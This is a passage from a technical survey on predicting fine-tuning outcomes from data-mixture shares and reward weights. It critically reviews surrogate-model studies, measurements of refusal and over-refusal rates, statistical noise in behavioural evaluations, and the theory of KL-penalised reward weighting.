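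One study fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on 250 random mixtures of 12 datasets and saved each model at four points during training, which gave 1,000 examples for fitting a network of about 12,000 parameters to predict fine-tuning outcomes. In cross-validation, which repeatedly fits on part of the data and tests on the rest, R² was 0.58 with 50 mixtures, 0.57 with 100, 0.74 with 150 and 0.81 with 250. The full set took 4,225 GPU-hours. These R² values are too high if the data were split by saved model rather than by run, because the network would then have been fitted on other saved models from the runs it was tested on.

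The researchers then trained models on the 50 mixtures with the best predicted scores. As a group, these scored well above the random mixtures, which is good evidence that the network can find regions with strong mixtures. The top mixture averaged 68.1, compared with 65.1 for a mixture chosen with the log-linear law, 63.2 for natural shares and 59.2 for equal shares. The log-linear law predicted loss here instead of scores, so the comparison doesn't show whether the gain over it came from using a neural network or from predicting scores.

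For three other models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the network's predictions generally had correlations above 0.75 with the actual scores. Shi and colleagues raised these above 0.9 by training each new model on 20 mixtures and fitting a linear correction. For a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, the mixture chosen using the uncorrected predictions scored 67.8, below the 68.5 from equal shares. The mixture chosen using the corrected predictions scored 69.1.

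The possible gain also depends on how much the mixtures differ. In *ADMIRE-BayesOpt*, nearly all the seven-billion-parameter models had average scores between about 57% and 60%, though the range was wider for the smallest model. An average error of 2.3 points, as in the first test by Siboni and Rostami, would be too large to rank those mixtures, but it would still allow someone to find a type of data that lowers a score by ten points.

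### Choosing a mixture from one run

FastMix adjusts the shares while a single proxy model trains. Tan and colleagues treat each share as a loss weight and sample all the domains equally often. After a training step with learning rate η, the derivative of the validation loss with respect to domain i's weight is

−η (g_val · g_i).

Here g_val is the gradient on the validation data and g_i is the gradient on domain i. If the two point in similar directions, FastMix raises the weight of domain i. At the end, it uses the weights as data shares for the target model, although weights and data shares are only roughly equivalent in practice.

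In the fine-tuning experiment, Tan and colleagues mixed data from eight domains for a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model, using a 1.5-billion-parameter proxy. They compared FastMix with RegMix and CLIMB, which were each limited to 64 proxy runs because of the compute required. Over four benchmarks in mathematics, code and science, the final models averaged 65.4 with FastMix and 59.9 with CLIMB, the next best. FastMix's search took 2.2 GPU-hours, compared with about 116 for each of the others, almost entirely because it trained one proxy instead of 64.

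The experiment tests the whole procedure with one final comparison and does not estimate how much results vary between seeds. The methods may also have optimized different objectives. The stated objective was the score on two mathematics tests, but FastMix needs a smooth objective, and Tan and colleagues recommend replacing such scores with a fine-tuning loss. FastMix does not predict the result of any other mixture, so a developer who later wants more safety data would have to run it again.

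Zhang records the loss on each domain during one fine-tuning run of Qwen3-1.7B and fits the curve a D^(−α) + b, where D is the number of training steps. Domains on which the model seems to learn slowly, has a high final loss or still has room to improve then get a larger share of the mixture. After the adjustment, scores rose from 23.2 to 27.0 on a code benchmark and from 54.5 to 58.1 on a tool-use benchmark. Two other benchmarks improved by about two points each.

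The fitted curves give little support for the adjustment. For the five domains with published fits, R² ranges from 0.18 to 0.64. In four of them, a is below 2 × 10⁻¹¹, so the fitted curve is flat to ten decimal places whatever the value of α. The speed of learning that Zhang infers from α is therefore arbitrary. A flat curve would have an R² of zero at best, so the published constants and R² values can't both be right.

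Even a perfect fit would describe only how each loss falls over time at one set of shares, not how the losses respond when the shares change. To measure that response, Zhang plans a second stage of runs that vary each share by up to 20%, and will fit a second-order formula to the results. For eight domains, such a formula has 36 independent terms per task, so the second stage would need 108 runs at three runs per term.

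## Experiments on safety, preference and reinforcement-learning data

A developer who adds refusals to a fine-tuning mixture wants to predict how often the model will refuse harmful requests and how often it will refuse harmless ones (over-refusal). Several groups have measured both rates on a series of mixtures. Most wanted to pick a good mixture for their own model, and didn't fit a formula or predict the result of an untried mixture. The measurements are therefore only indirect evidence about prediction, but they show what kind of curve a surrogate would have to fit.

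### Reversals that rest on a few prompts

In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) fine-tuned a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters on 1,539 refusals, 280 helpful answers to harmless requests and a varying amount of general data. They raised the share of general data from 10% to 60% across six runs and tested each model on 16 harmful and 34 harmless prompts. The table gives five of the six results.

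| General data | Harmful prompts refused, of 16 | Harmless prompts refused, of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 11 |
| 30% | 16 | 5 |
| 40% | 15 | 3 |
| 50% | 14 | 2 |
| 60% | 15 | 4 |

Refusal of harmful prompts is saturated up to 30% general data. Over-refusal falls from 32% to 6%, then rises to 12% at the last step. The log-linear law cannot represent that rise, but the rise is a difference of only two prompts out of 34. The final model from the same project gives an idea of the noise, because it refused four harmless prompts while the 50% model refused two, although its mixture was almost the same (48.3% general data). Each model would need to be tested on about 184 harmless prompts for a rise from 5.9% to 11.8% to be twice its standard error. The earlier drop from 11 refusals to two is much harder to attribute to chance.

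The scan varied the size of the training set as well as the shares. The number of refusals stayed at 1,539, so adding general data increased the training set from about 2,000 to about 4,500 examples and reduced the share of refusals from 76% to 34%. In a surrogate fitted to these runs, the effect of longer training would appear as an effect of the mixture. The choice of harmless examples also mattered. In an earlier pair of runs, Menezes and colleagues added 135 helpful examples, less than 4% of the mixture, and over-refusal fell from eight prompts to four. Many of the added examples were repeated examples of helping someone in a crisis, the kind of request the previous version had wrongly refused.

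### The same ratio on five models

In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) used far larger test sets, with 1,254 harmful and 10,823 harmless prompts. They fine-tuned five models that can handle Arabic on mixtures with 5% to 30% refusals. Each cell below gives the percentages of harmful and harmless prompts refused, in that order.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | 5% refusals | 20% refusals | 30% refusals |
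|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 86.2 / 19.4 | 92.4 / 17.7 | 94.7 / 25.8 | 94.7 / 28.1 |
| Fanar 9B | 74.7 / 28.8 | 79.0 / 8.6 | 86.8 / 13.3 | not in this scan |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.6 / 10.6 | 93.5 / 26.1 | 96.2 / 34.9 | 95.5 / 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 71.1 / 9.5 | 92.0 / 22.6 | 95.8 / 32.4 | 96.3 / 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.9 / 8.3 | 92.0 / 18.8 | 95.8 / 27.8 | 96.0 / 30.6 |

For ALLaM, cutting refusals from 30% of the data to 5% lowered over-refusal by ten points and refusal of harmful prompts by only two. Fanar's scan went only up to 25% refusals, and cutting them from there to 5% lowered over-refusal by six points and refusal of harmful prompts by nine. In a separate run with 30% refusals, Fanar refused 88.3% of harmful prompts and 13.1% of harmless ones after 300 steps, close to its results at 25%. A developer who used a surrogate fitted to ALLaM to choose a mixture for Fanar would end up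 with a model that answers one harmful prompt in five.

On the other four models, most of the gain on harmful prompts had already appeared at 5% refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites a similar earlier finding by Bianchi and colleagues, that about 5% refusals was often enough for a model to answer about 95% of toxic prompts safely. The curve is therefore probably steepest between 0% and 5%, where Zbib and colleagues have no runs. The model before fine-tuning can't be used as the 0% point, because fine-tuning on harmless data alone can weaken refusals.

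ALLaM and Fanar have enough runs for a rough test of prediction. The runs with 5%, 15% and 25% refusals determine the log-linear law completely, and the table compares its predictions with the other runs in each scan. The law predicts the percentage of prompts the model answers, which is then converted back to a percentage of refusals.

| Refusal rate | 10% refusals: predicted, observed | 20% refusals: predicted, observed | 30% refusals: predicted, observed |
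|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar, harmful prompts | 83.5, 84.1 | 87.4, 86.8 | not in this scan |
| Fanar, harmless prompts | 12.3, 11.3 | 14.6, 13.3 | not in this scan |
| ALLaM, harmful prompts | 94.0, 94.8 | 94.4, 94.7 | 94.4, 94.7 |
| ALLaM, harmless prompts | 21.4, 24.3 | 26.2, 25.8 | 28.9, 28.1 |

The average error is 0.9 points. When Zbib and colleagues repeated selected mixtures with three seeds, the standard deviation was 0.1 to 0.6 points for harmless prompts and 0.4 to 1.1 for harmful ones. Most of the errors are therefore not much larger than the noise. Refusal rates seem to change smoothly with the data share in this range. But averaging the two neighbouring runs predicts the results at 10% and 20% about as well as the law does, so the test isn't evidence for this particular formula.

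Other runs in the study are less reassuring. Zbib and colleagues trained ALLaM on 20% refusals four more times, with the examples arranged differently in the training file. Those models refused between 83.9% and 89.4% of harmful prompts, compared with 94.7% in the table. The training software reshuffled the file, so the arrangement probably didn't cause the difference. Zbib and colleagues warn that they did not equalize the amount of training across runs and that their scans do not isolate the ratio's effect. Training length had a large effect. With 30% refusals, ALLaM's over-refusal fell from 39.9% after 50 steps to 19.5% after 200, about twice as much as it changed across the whole range of ratios.

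They also trained on refusals alone. Three of the models refused more than 80% of harmless prompts within ten steps, and both Qwen models did so within 30 steps. Optimal designs favour corner runs like these, which use only one type of data, but such runs would be of little use here.

### A grid of counts

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, varied the number of examples in two stages. In the first, they trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model seven times on safety data alone, using 600 to 1,800 examples, and tested each version on 2,000 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones that look harmful. Unsafe answers fell from 2.75% with 600 examples to 1.00% with 1,000, then levelled off at 0.70%. Over-refusal stayed between 11.4% and 13.0%. The share of safety data was 100% in all seven runs, so a surrogate with only shares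 as input would predict the same unsafe rate for all of them.

The second stage mixed in harmless requests that look harmful, paired with helpful answers. The table gives the over-refusal rate for the 15 combinations.

| Safety examples | 600 harmless | 800 harmless | 1,000 harmless | 1,200 harmless | 1,400 harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.2% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| 1,200 | 4.0% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
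| 1,400 | 5.0% | 2.4% | 4.2% | 2.0% | 1.6% |

Adding the first 600 harmless examples to 1,000 safety examples cut over-refusal from 13.0% to 3.2%, but nearly doubled unsafe answers, from 1.00% to 1.90%. The rates in the table mostly fall from left to right, with a few reversals. The largest reversal, from 2.4% to 4.2%, is a difference of nine prompts, or 1.6 standard errors. Fitting a smooth surface to all 15 runs would average out much of this noise, whereas choosing the best cell would partly select for luck. Li and colleagues chose 1,200 examples of each kind, which gave 1.1% unsafe answers and 1.4% over-refusal, but these results are statistically indistinguishable from those of several neighbouring cells.

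The low rates did not carry over to other test prompts. The same model, trained on the chosen data with a different learning rate and batch size, gave unsafe answers to 4.4% of harmful prompts, averaged over six test sets, and refused 27.7% of harmless ones, averaged over five. The same procedure produced the training examples and the validation prompts for over-refusal, which probably made those prompts easier. Even a surrogate that predicted the validation rates perfectly would have badly underestimated over-refusal on the test sets. Qwen3.5-9B, trained on the same data, gave unsafe answers to 9.7% of harmful prompts and refused 15.9% of harmless ones, so the balance between safety and over-refusal again depended on the base model.

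Adding safety data can make a model more or less safe, depending on the data. *DataRx* (2026) mixed safety examples into fine-tuning on school mathematics problems. Adding more examples from the BeaverTails dataset made the models less safe. A few examples from the Aegis dataset made them much safer, but adding more sometimes increased successful attacks again. The kind of harmless data also matters. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) aimed to make models refuse certain political prompts. Adding harmless counterparts of those prompts cut wrongful refusals near the boundary by 48 points on a Qwen model and 53 on an R1 model, while correct refusals fell by only three and four points. A surrogate that treats all safety data as one domain will not capture these differences.

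The results also depend on when a developer tests the model. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) measured safety right after safety training and again after further fine-tuning on other data. As the share of safety examples rose, the later measurement improved faster than the earlier one, while general usefulness gradually declined. A developer who expects customers to fine-tune the model would therefore need to fit predictions to the later measurement.

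### How many runs a smooth curve needs

Under the rule of three runs per parameter, fitting either the log-linear law or the second-order Scheffé polynomial to two domains takes nine runs. None of the scans that varied a single quantity has that many. Menezes and colleagues had six, and Zbib and colleagues had only three for each of three models, which leaves no runs for checking the fit. With three domains (refusals, harmless look-alikes and general data), the log-linear law takes 12 runs and the polynomial 18. If the number of examples matters as well as the shares, a second-order polynomial in the three counts has ten terms and takes 30 runs.

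The spacing of the runs matters as much as their number. Much of the change can happen below 5% refusals, so a developer would learn more from runs at 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% than from equal steps between 5% and 30%. A suspected reversal needs several seeds on both sides of the turning point, because a polynomial will bend to fit one unlucky run.

### The error in a behavioural rate

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 2% of dangerous requests. On 200 test prompts, it will fail about four times, and the standard error of the measured rate is

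√(0.02 × 0.98 / 200) = 0.0099,

or one percentage point, half the rate itself. If the developer sees four failures, a 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8% to 5.0%. The model has a 24% chance of failing at most twice and so looking like a model with a rate of 1% or less. For the difference between 2% and 1% to be twice its standard error, each model needs about 1,200 prompts. Even a model with no failures on 200 prompts could plausibly have a true rate of 1.5%.

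Rare failures are especially hard to fit with the log-linear law, which depends on the logarithm of the rate above its floor. If the floor is zero, four failures in 200 give that logarithm a standard error of about 0.5, seven times the error at a rate of 50%. With no failures, the logarithm is undefined. Fitting the failure counts directly with a binomial model handles zeros properly but adds no information. Saturated results are just as uninformative about the slope. In three of the Portuguese runs, the model refused all 16 harmful prompts, which is compatible with a true refusal rate of 83%.

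Testing every model on the same prompts makes comparisons between mixtures more precise, because an unusually hard set of prompts affects all the models. But the fit can't average out this shared error, so the predicted rate may be too high or too low for every mixture. Differences between training runs add further error, as they do for loss.

Errors in grading don't shrink as the number of prompts grows. For their final model, Menezes and colleagues used a keyword rule that counted six of 218 responses as failures to refuse. They read the six and found that only one complied with a harmful request, which lowered the failure rate from 2.8% to 0.5%. Zbib and colleagues found that their automatic judge agreed with human labels on 88.7% of 300 responses. On a balanced part of that sample, the judge's labels gave an over-refusal rate of 16.7% and a refusal rate on harmful prompts of 82.0%, compared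 with 23.3% and 76.7% from the human labels. If a judge makes the same errors on every mixture, the ranking of mixtures may still be correct. But a mixture that changes how a model words its refusals can also change how often the judge recognizes them.

Refusal and safety are also different outcomes. In the Arabic study, people judged that 44 responses to harmful prompts were not effective refusals, but only 25 of these were harmful. Others were confused or steered the user somewhere safe. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) followed a one-billion-parameter Llama model through five passes of ordinary instruction tuning. The model gave harmful answers less often, even though it complied with more of the requests. It would therefore have looked less safe over time if judged by a surrogate for refusal, but safer if judged by a surrogate for harmful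 answers.

### Preference data

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training, raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the rejected one. In *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*, Yang, Liu and Li (2026) used DPO with 500 helpfulness pairs, 500 harmlessness pairs and either 0, 269, 538 or 1,076 privacy pairs. In the privacy pairs, the preferred answer withholds an invented identifier and the rejected one reveals it. They measured harmlessness as the percentage of 150 held-out pairs in which the model gave the preferred answer the higher probability.

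| Privacy pairs | Share of harmlessness pairs | Harmlessness accuracy, 270M model, 5 seeds | Harmlessness accuracy, 2B model, 3 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 46.1% | 44.4% |
| 269 | 39% | 44.1% | 43.1% |
| 538 | 33% | 43.6% | 43.1% |
| 1,076 | 24% | 42.7% | 48.9% |

The smaller model's accuracy fell steadily as privacy pairs replaced harmlessness pairs. The drop is about five of the 150 test pairs, but it is more than three times its standard error across seeds. The larger model didn't show this trend. Its accuracy was highest with the most privacy pairs, but the standard deviation between seeds there was 7.3 points, so the apparent rise may well be noise. All the accuracies are below chance (50%) and each run lasted only 100 steps, so neither series is a good basis for a law about harmlessness.

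The privacy outcome was more regular. Yang and colleagues measured the average log probability the model gave to the hidden part of each identifier, and it fell with every increase in privacy pairs on both models. Log probability is continuous, like loss, whereas accuracy counts right and wrong pairs. The contrast is only suggestive because it comes from two models and four ratios, but it matches the advantage of loss over benchmark scores in pretraining.

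A smooth training measure can fail to reflect the model's behaviour. In one attempt at preference training, Menezes and colleagues reached almost perfect accuracy on the training pairs, yet the model refused none of 16 held-out harmful prompts. DPO had changed the relative probability of the two fixed answers in each pair, but not how the model began its own answers. Even a surrogate that predicted the training measure accurately would therefore have wrongly forecast success.

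The outcome also depends on the base model. Zbib and colleagues applied DPO with the same kind of preference data to models that had already learned to refuse. Qwen2.5 7B became less cautious, with over-refusal falling from 18.6% to 13.7% and refusal of harmful prompts from 92.4% to 89.5%. Llama became more cautious, with over-refusal rising from 22.0% to 31.3% and refusal of harmful prompts from 92.8% to 96.2%.

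Zhang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Problems*, choose the weights on preference data without a surrogate. They apply their method to training reward models, which score answers for reinforcement learning, and to aligning a language model directly. They use the nested formulation described earlier, but with several validation losses in the outer problem, such as one for helpfulness and one for toxicity. Given a priority λ_i for each validation loss f_i, the method minimizes the largest of the products λ_i f_i.

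This rule can find compromises that a weighted sum never selects. Suppose three data weightings have helpfulness and toxicity losses of (1.0, 2.0), (1.6, 1.6) and (2.0, 1.0). One of the two extremes always has a lower weighted sum than the middle weighting, whatever the priorities. With equal priorities, minimizing the larger loss selects the middle one. Zhang and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges to a point where no small change improves every objective at once. The proof assumes that the inner training problem is convex, which is not true of neural networks in general. A developer can find different compromises by varying the priorities, but each set of priorities requires a new optimization, and the method doesn't predict the results of data weights it hasn't tried.

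### MoDoMoDo

A data mixture that works well for SFT may not prepare a model well for reinforcement learning. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) found that training on more SFT examples raised a Mistral model's scores both before and after reinforcement learning. For Qwen3 models, it raised scores before reinforcement learning but made no difference to scores afterwards. Fitting a surrogate for the final result therefore requires runs that include reinforcement learning.

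Liang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested this most directly in *MoDoMoDo*. They used GRPO to train a two-billion-parameter vision-language model on five datasets.

| Dataset | Task | Examples | Reward besides format |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | Locate a named object | 5,997 | Overlap with the correct box |
| LISA | Locate an object from a description | 1,326 | Overlap with the correct box |
| GeoQAV | Geometry questions | 1,969 | Correct answer |
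| SAT | Spatial questions | 15,000 | Correct answer |
| ScienceQA | Science questions with images | 6,218 | Correct answer |

Every dataset also had a reward for correctly formatted answers, weighted half as much as the main reward. Training lasted 2,000 steps but stopped early if a dataset ran out, so some mixtures may have had less training than others. The outcome was the percentage of correct answers on four benchmarks outside the training data, covering charts, infographics, mathematics and general knowledge, with 7,201 questions in total.

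The researchers trained 41 mixtures. The first 11 were each dataset alone, each combination of four in equal parts, and all five in equal parts. Simple rules based on those results suggested another 20. They then fitted the quadratic surrogate

g(w) = b + a_1 w_1 + ... + a_5 w_5 + ½ Σ C_ij w_i w_j,

where w_i are the mixture weights and the sum covers all pairs i and j. On the simplex, this is the second-order Scheffé polynomial, with 15 independent terms for five domains. A linear surrogate had failed to fit the results even with all the runs. Finally, they trained ten new mixtures with high predicted scores.

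The surrogate's reported accuracy is too optimistic. Liang and colleagues split the runs at random five times, fitted the quadratic to 80% of them each time, tested it on the rest, and kept the fit with the highest test R². With 31 earlier runs, each fit used about 25 results to estimate 15 terms and was tested on about six mixtures. Three runs per term would have required 45 runs. R² on six mixtures varies a lot by chance, so keeping the best of five fits favours a lucky split.

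The ten new mixtures are a better test.

| Group of mixtures | Number | Average score | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single datasets, four of five, and all five | 11 | 47.1% | 42.2% | 51.5% |
| Simple rules | 20 | 48.5% | 44.7% | 51.3% |
| Quadratic surrogate | 10 | 49.7% | 48.2% | 51.0% |

All ten mixtures beat the equal mixture of five datasets, which scored 46.1%, and their average was the highest of the three groups, so the surrogate had evidently found a good region. But it did not improve on the best mixture already available, and leaving out COCO gave the highest score of all. The headline gain of 5.24 points over the equal mixture came from one of the simple rules, which gives more weight to datasets whose removal lowers the score, while the surrogate's best mixture gained 4.95 points.

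There is reason to doubt the size of both gains, because the equal mixture's score is strangely low. Averaging the five mixtures that leave out one dataset gives equal shares, and so does averaging the five single-dataset mixtures. For any second-order polynomial, those two groups of results fix the prediction for equal shares. The single datasets averaged 45.48% and the combinations of four averaged 48.94%, so the prediction is

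45.48 + (16/15) × (48.94 − 45.48) = 49.2%.

The observed score is three points lower. Either the true surface has a dip in the centre that a quadratic can't represent, or noise lowered the score in this run. A gap this large would be unremarkable if the standard deviation between runs were about 1.4 points. The winning rule's mixture also suggests noise, because it is close to equal shares. Applied to the published scores, the rule gives about 13% COCO, 23% LISA, 20% GeoQAV, 25% SAT and 19% ScienceQA, so no share moved more than eight points from equal. If equal shares really scored 49.2%, the rule's gain would be about two points instead of five. All the runs used one seed, so the published results can't show which explanation is right.

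### Twelve seeds for each mixture

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured seed noise directly in *DataFlex-RL*. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO on mathematics, logic and science prompts and scored it on 12 benchmarks, giving the three subjects equal weight. They compared a static mixture of equal shares with three policies that changed the shares during training but always kept at least 5% of each subject. They used the same 12 seeds for every policy.

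| Policy gives more weight to | Gain over the static mixture, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects with lower rewards | 0.45 | −0.09 to 1.00 |
| Subjects with larger reward differences between answers, or few prompts so far | 0.61 | −0.02 to 1.25 |
| Subjects whose reward is changing fastest | 0.16 | −0.61 to 0.93 |

Every interval includes zero, although reinforcement learning with equal shares had raised the score by 7.76 points, so the model had plenty of room to learn. The first two intervals are also compatible with a gain of one point, so the policies could still be useful. But a second set of 12 runs with equal shares, which served as the baseline for other methods, averaged 49.77%, compared with 49.00% for the static mixture. All three policies scored below that second set, and their gains were smaller than the 0.77-point gap.

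The intervals imply that the difference between two policies has a standard deviation of about 0.9 to 1.2 points across matched seeds. With one run per policy, only differences of roughly two points or more would be distinguishable from noise. Confirming a true gain of 0.45 points would take about 15 seeds, and confirming a gain of 0.16 would take about 230. Noise this large also limits surrogate models. A second-order polynomial for three domains needs 18 runs, at three runs per term. With a standard deviation of 0.8 points per run, its typical prediction error would be almost 0.5 points, so it couldn't reliably rank good mixtures that differ by only half a point.

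Liang and colleagues didn't fit a surrogate or train other fixed mixtures, so an unequal fixed mixture might still do better or worse than equal shares. Their benchmarks also match the training subjects, whereas the MoDoMoDo benchmarks were all new tasks, for which the choice of data may matter more. Both studies indicate that single runs are weak evidence of differences of a point or two.

The results also varied between models. On Llama 3.1 8B, again with 12 seeds, all three policies scored lower on average than the static mixture. The policy with the largest gain on Qwen had the largest loss, 1.8 points. The policy based on changing rewards lost 0.1 points on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and gained 1.4 on the 14-billion-parameter one, though each of these sizes had only three seeds.

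The ranking of training methods depended more on which benchmarks were included than on how they were weighted. The researchers scored nine methods on an instruction-tuned Qwen model, using both a balanced average of all 12 benchmarks and an average of five mathematics tests and one science test. The rank correlation between the two orderings was −0.33. When they kept all 12 benchmarks and changed only the weights, the correlation was 0.88. Fitting a separate surrogate to each subject avoids new training when priorities change, but only for subjects that the original runs measured.

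## Weights on rewards and loss terms

Reinforcement learning runs are noisy, so a developer may need fewer of them if they know in advance roughly how rewards should respond to changes in their weights. Theory partly determines this response, including the direction in which each reward moves when its own weight rises and how the predictions for different rewards are related. But the theory assumes that training finds the best possible model, which real runs only approach.

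### The ideal policy under a KL penalty

A policy is the model seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. Call the reference policy π_0, the rewards of answer y r_1(y), ..., r_K(y), and their weighted sum w·r(y). With a KL penalty, training maximizes

E_π[w·r] − β KL(π‖π_0),

where E_π is the average over answers drawn from policy π, and KL(π‖π_0) is the average of log(π/π_0) over the same answers. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward:

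π_w(y) = π_0(y) exp(w·r(y)/β) / Z(w), where Z(w) = E_0[exp(w·r/β)].

E_0 is the average over answers from the reference policy. To prove the formula, first solve it for the weighted reward, which gives w·r(y) = β log(π_w(y)/π_0(y)) + β log Z(w). Substituting this into the objective turns it into

β log Z(w) − β KL(π‖π_w).

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is a penalty that is zero only if π = π_w. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) describes π_w as an exponential tilting of the reference policy. At β = 0.1, if one answer's weighted reward is 0.1 higher than another's, the tilting multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by 2.7.

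The optimal value of the objective is therefore V(w) = β log E_0[exp(w·r/β)]. Its first derivatives are the expected rewards of the trained model, and its second derivatives are their covariances divided by β:

∂V/∂w_k = E_w[r_k]

∂²V/∂w_j∂w_k = Cov_w(r_j, r_k) / β.

E_w and Cov_w are the expectation and covariance over answers from π_w. No combination of rewards can have negative variance, so V is convex. These results also hold after averaging over many prompts.

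Each expected reward rises with its own weight when the other weights stay fixed, at a rate equal to its variance divided by β. Cross-effects are symmetric, so raising the weight on brevity changes expected correctness at the same rate as raising the weight on correctness changes expected brevity. Separate linear surrogates for three rewards have 12 coefficients in total. Deriving all three from one quadratic V leaves nine, because the slopes must form a symmetric matrix.

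A developer can also estimate slopes from a trained model by sampling its answers, scoring them on every reward, and computing the covariances. Each run then gives both the average rewards and their slopes. In principle, samples from the reference model alone are enough. Gans gives an identity for a single reward that expresses any average under the tilted policy as a weighted average over reference answers. The identity extends to several rewards, with each answer given the weight exp(w·r/β). The estimate fails when training favours answers that the reference model almost never writes. Suppose such an answer has a probability of one in 10,000 and a weighted reward one point above all others. At β = 0.05, tilting multiplies its relative odds by e^20, or about 485 million, so the tilted policy would almost always give it. A sample of 1,000 reference answers would probably not contain it.

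### Which predictions need no KL penalty

The rule about a reward's own weight holds much more widely. Suppose two runs use weights w and w′, and end with expected rewards m and m′ and penalties c and c′. If each run found the best reachable model for its own weights, then

w·m − c ≥ w·m′ − c′ and w′·m′ − c′ ≥ w′·m − c.

Adding the two inequalities gives (w − w′)·(m − m′) ≥ 0. If the runs differ only in the weight on reward k, the run with the higher weight can't have the lower expected reward k. This holds for any network and any penalty, provided both runs reach their optimum.

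The rule also works for loss terms with the sign reversed, so at the optimum, raising the weight on one loss can't raise that loss. In training on the whole dataset, sampling shares are equivalent to loss weights, so the rule should apply to them too. Yet in *Aioli* the loss on books rose when the mixture was nearly all books. Those models evidently had not reached the optimum for their mixtures, and the same could happen with loss weights.

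If the weights sum to one, with w on the first reward and 1 − w on the second, raising a reward's weight can lower that reward's expected value. Suppose the second reward is always three times the first. The weighted sum is then (3 − 2w) times the first reward, so moving w from 0 to 1 cuts the total incentive to a third while the KL penalty stays the same, and the expected first reward falls. Only the difference between the first and second expected rewards must rise with w, so a reward that falls as its weight rises is not proof of noise or failed training.

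### Two answers, two rewards

Take a prompt with two possible answers, equally likely under the reference policy. The first earns one point on reward 1 and nothing on reward 2, and the second does the opposite. With weights w and 1 − w, the ideal model gives the first answer with probability

σ((2w − 1)/β), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Moving w from 0.4 to 0.6 raises this share from 0.45 to 0.55 at β = 1, and from 0.02 to 0.98 at β = 0.05. Suppose a developer trains at w = 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1, then fits a quadratic to the four shares.

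| w | True share, β = 1 | Quadratic, β = 1 | True share, β = 0.05 | Quadratic, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.10 |

The quadratic is almost exact with the strong penalty, but with the weak penalty it predicts a rise of 24 percentage points between w = 0.4 and w = 0.6, when the true rise is 96. Its R² on the four weak-penalty runs is still 0.90, which many developers would accept. A cubic passes through all four points but predicts 0.73 at w = 0.6.

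Even with the right formula, these four runs cannot locate the switch, because they all lie where the curve is flat. If the reference model gave the first answer only 2% of the time, the switch would come at w = 0.60 instead of 0.50. The four runs would still give almost the same results, with about one answer in 500 changed at w = 0.75. Locating the switch requires a run with w between 0.25 and 0.75.

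Real evaluations average over many prompts, and each prompt has its own switching point. If these switching points are spread evenly between w = 0.3 and w = 0.7, the average share rises steadily across that range, and the quadratic's error at w = 0.4 is 13 percentage points rather than 36. This smoothing would help least on narrow test sets, such as a few dozen similar dangerous requests.

### Jumps when there is no penalty

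As β approaches zero, the curve in the example becomes a step. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) studies such steps for language models in general. It treats writing an answer as a series of next-token choices, with later rewards discounted. Its theorems require the sets of possible texts and tokens to be compact and the rewards to be continuous. Both conditions hold when the vocabulary is finite and the text has a maximum length.

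Xu first shows that if no reward changes by more than ε, the best achievable value of each choice changes by at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The optimal policy is also a continuous function of the rewards if every situation has a unique best choice, both for the current rewards and for all similar ones. But if two or more choices tie, an arbitrarily small change in the rewards can make any one of them the only best choice. A policy that had divided its probability equally among m tied choices then moves a fraction (m − 1)/m of it to that choice.

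Ties are common in practice because many different correct solutions to a mathematics problem earn the same reward. A tiny reward for brevity breaks the tie in favour of the shortest solution. Xu uses this to explain why models ignore length limits and formats that the reward omits, and why small extra rewards can correct these failures. The first 0.01 of weight on a new reward may therefore change behaviour more than the next 0.5. A surrogate fitted to runs at weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 could place that change only somewhere between 0 and 0.25.

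Xu proves that an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for varied answers, restores continuity but makes behaviour more random. The bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty with a reference policy that makes all answers equally likely, so the derivation above shows how strong the effect is. A reward between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, so its expected value changes by at most 1/(4β) per unit of its own weight. At β = 0.05, a weight change of 0.1 could still move the expected reward by up to half its range, which a developer with widely spaced runs couldn't distinguish from a jump.

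These results apply to optimal policies. A run that stops after a few hundred updates may be far from the optimum, so it may show a smaller change than the theory predicts, or none at all.

### How reward weights differ from data shares

The effect of a reward weight depends on the reward's scale, whereas a data share is always a fraction of the examples or tokens. If a reward model produces scores from −10 to 10 and a correctness check gives 0 or 1, the reward model's scores could easily dominate under equal weights. GDPO removes this difference in scale by standardizing each reward within the group of answers to a prompt, but how much each reward is rescaled then depends on which answers the model samples. The update no longer optimizes a fixed weighted sum of the original rewards, so the convexity result doesn't strictly apply.

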